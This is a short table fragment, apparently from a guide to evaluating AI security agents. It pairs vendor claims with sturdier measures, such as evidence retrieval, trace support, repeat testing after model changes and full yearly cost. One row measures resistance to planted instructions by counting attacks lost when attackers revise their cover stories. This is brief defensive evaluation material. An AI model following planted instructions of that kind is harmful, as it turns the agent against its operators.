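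| Convincing written explanation | Share of the required evidence that the agent retrieved, and share of its claims that the trace supports |
| Difference between two vendors' totals | Attacks on which the vendors disagree, compared with how often each disagrees with itself |
| Resistance to planted instructions | Attacks lost when the attacker can invent and revise cover stories |
| Result on the day of purchase | The same cases and some new ones after every model change |
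| Licence price | Expected yearly cost, including analysts' time and missed attacks |
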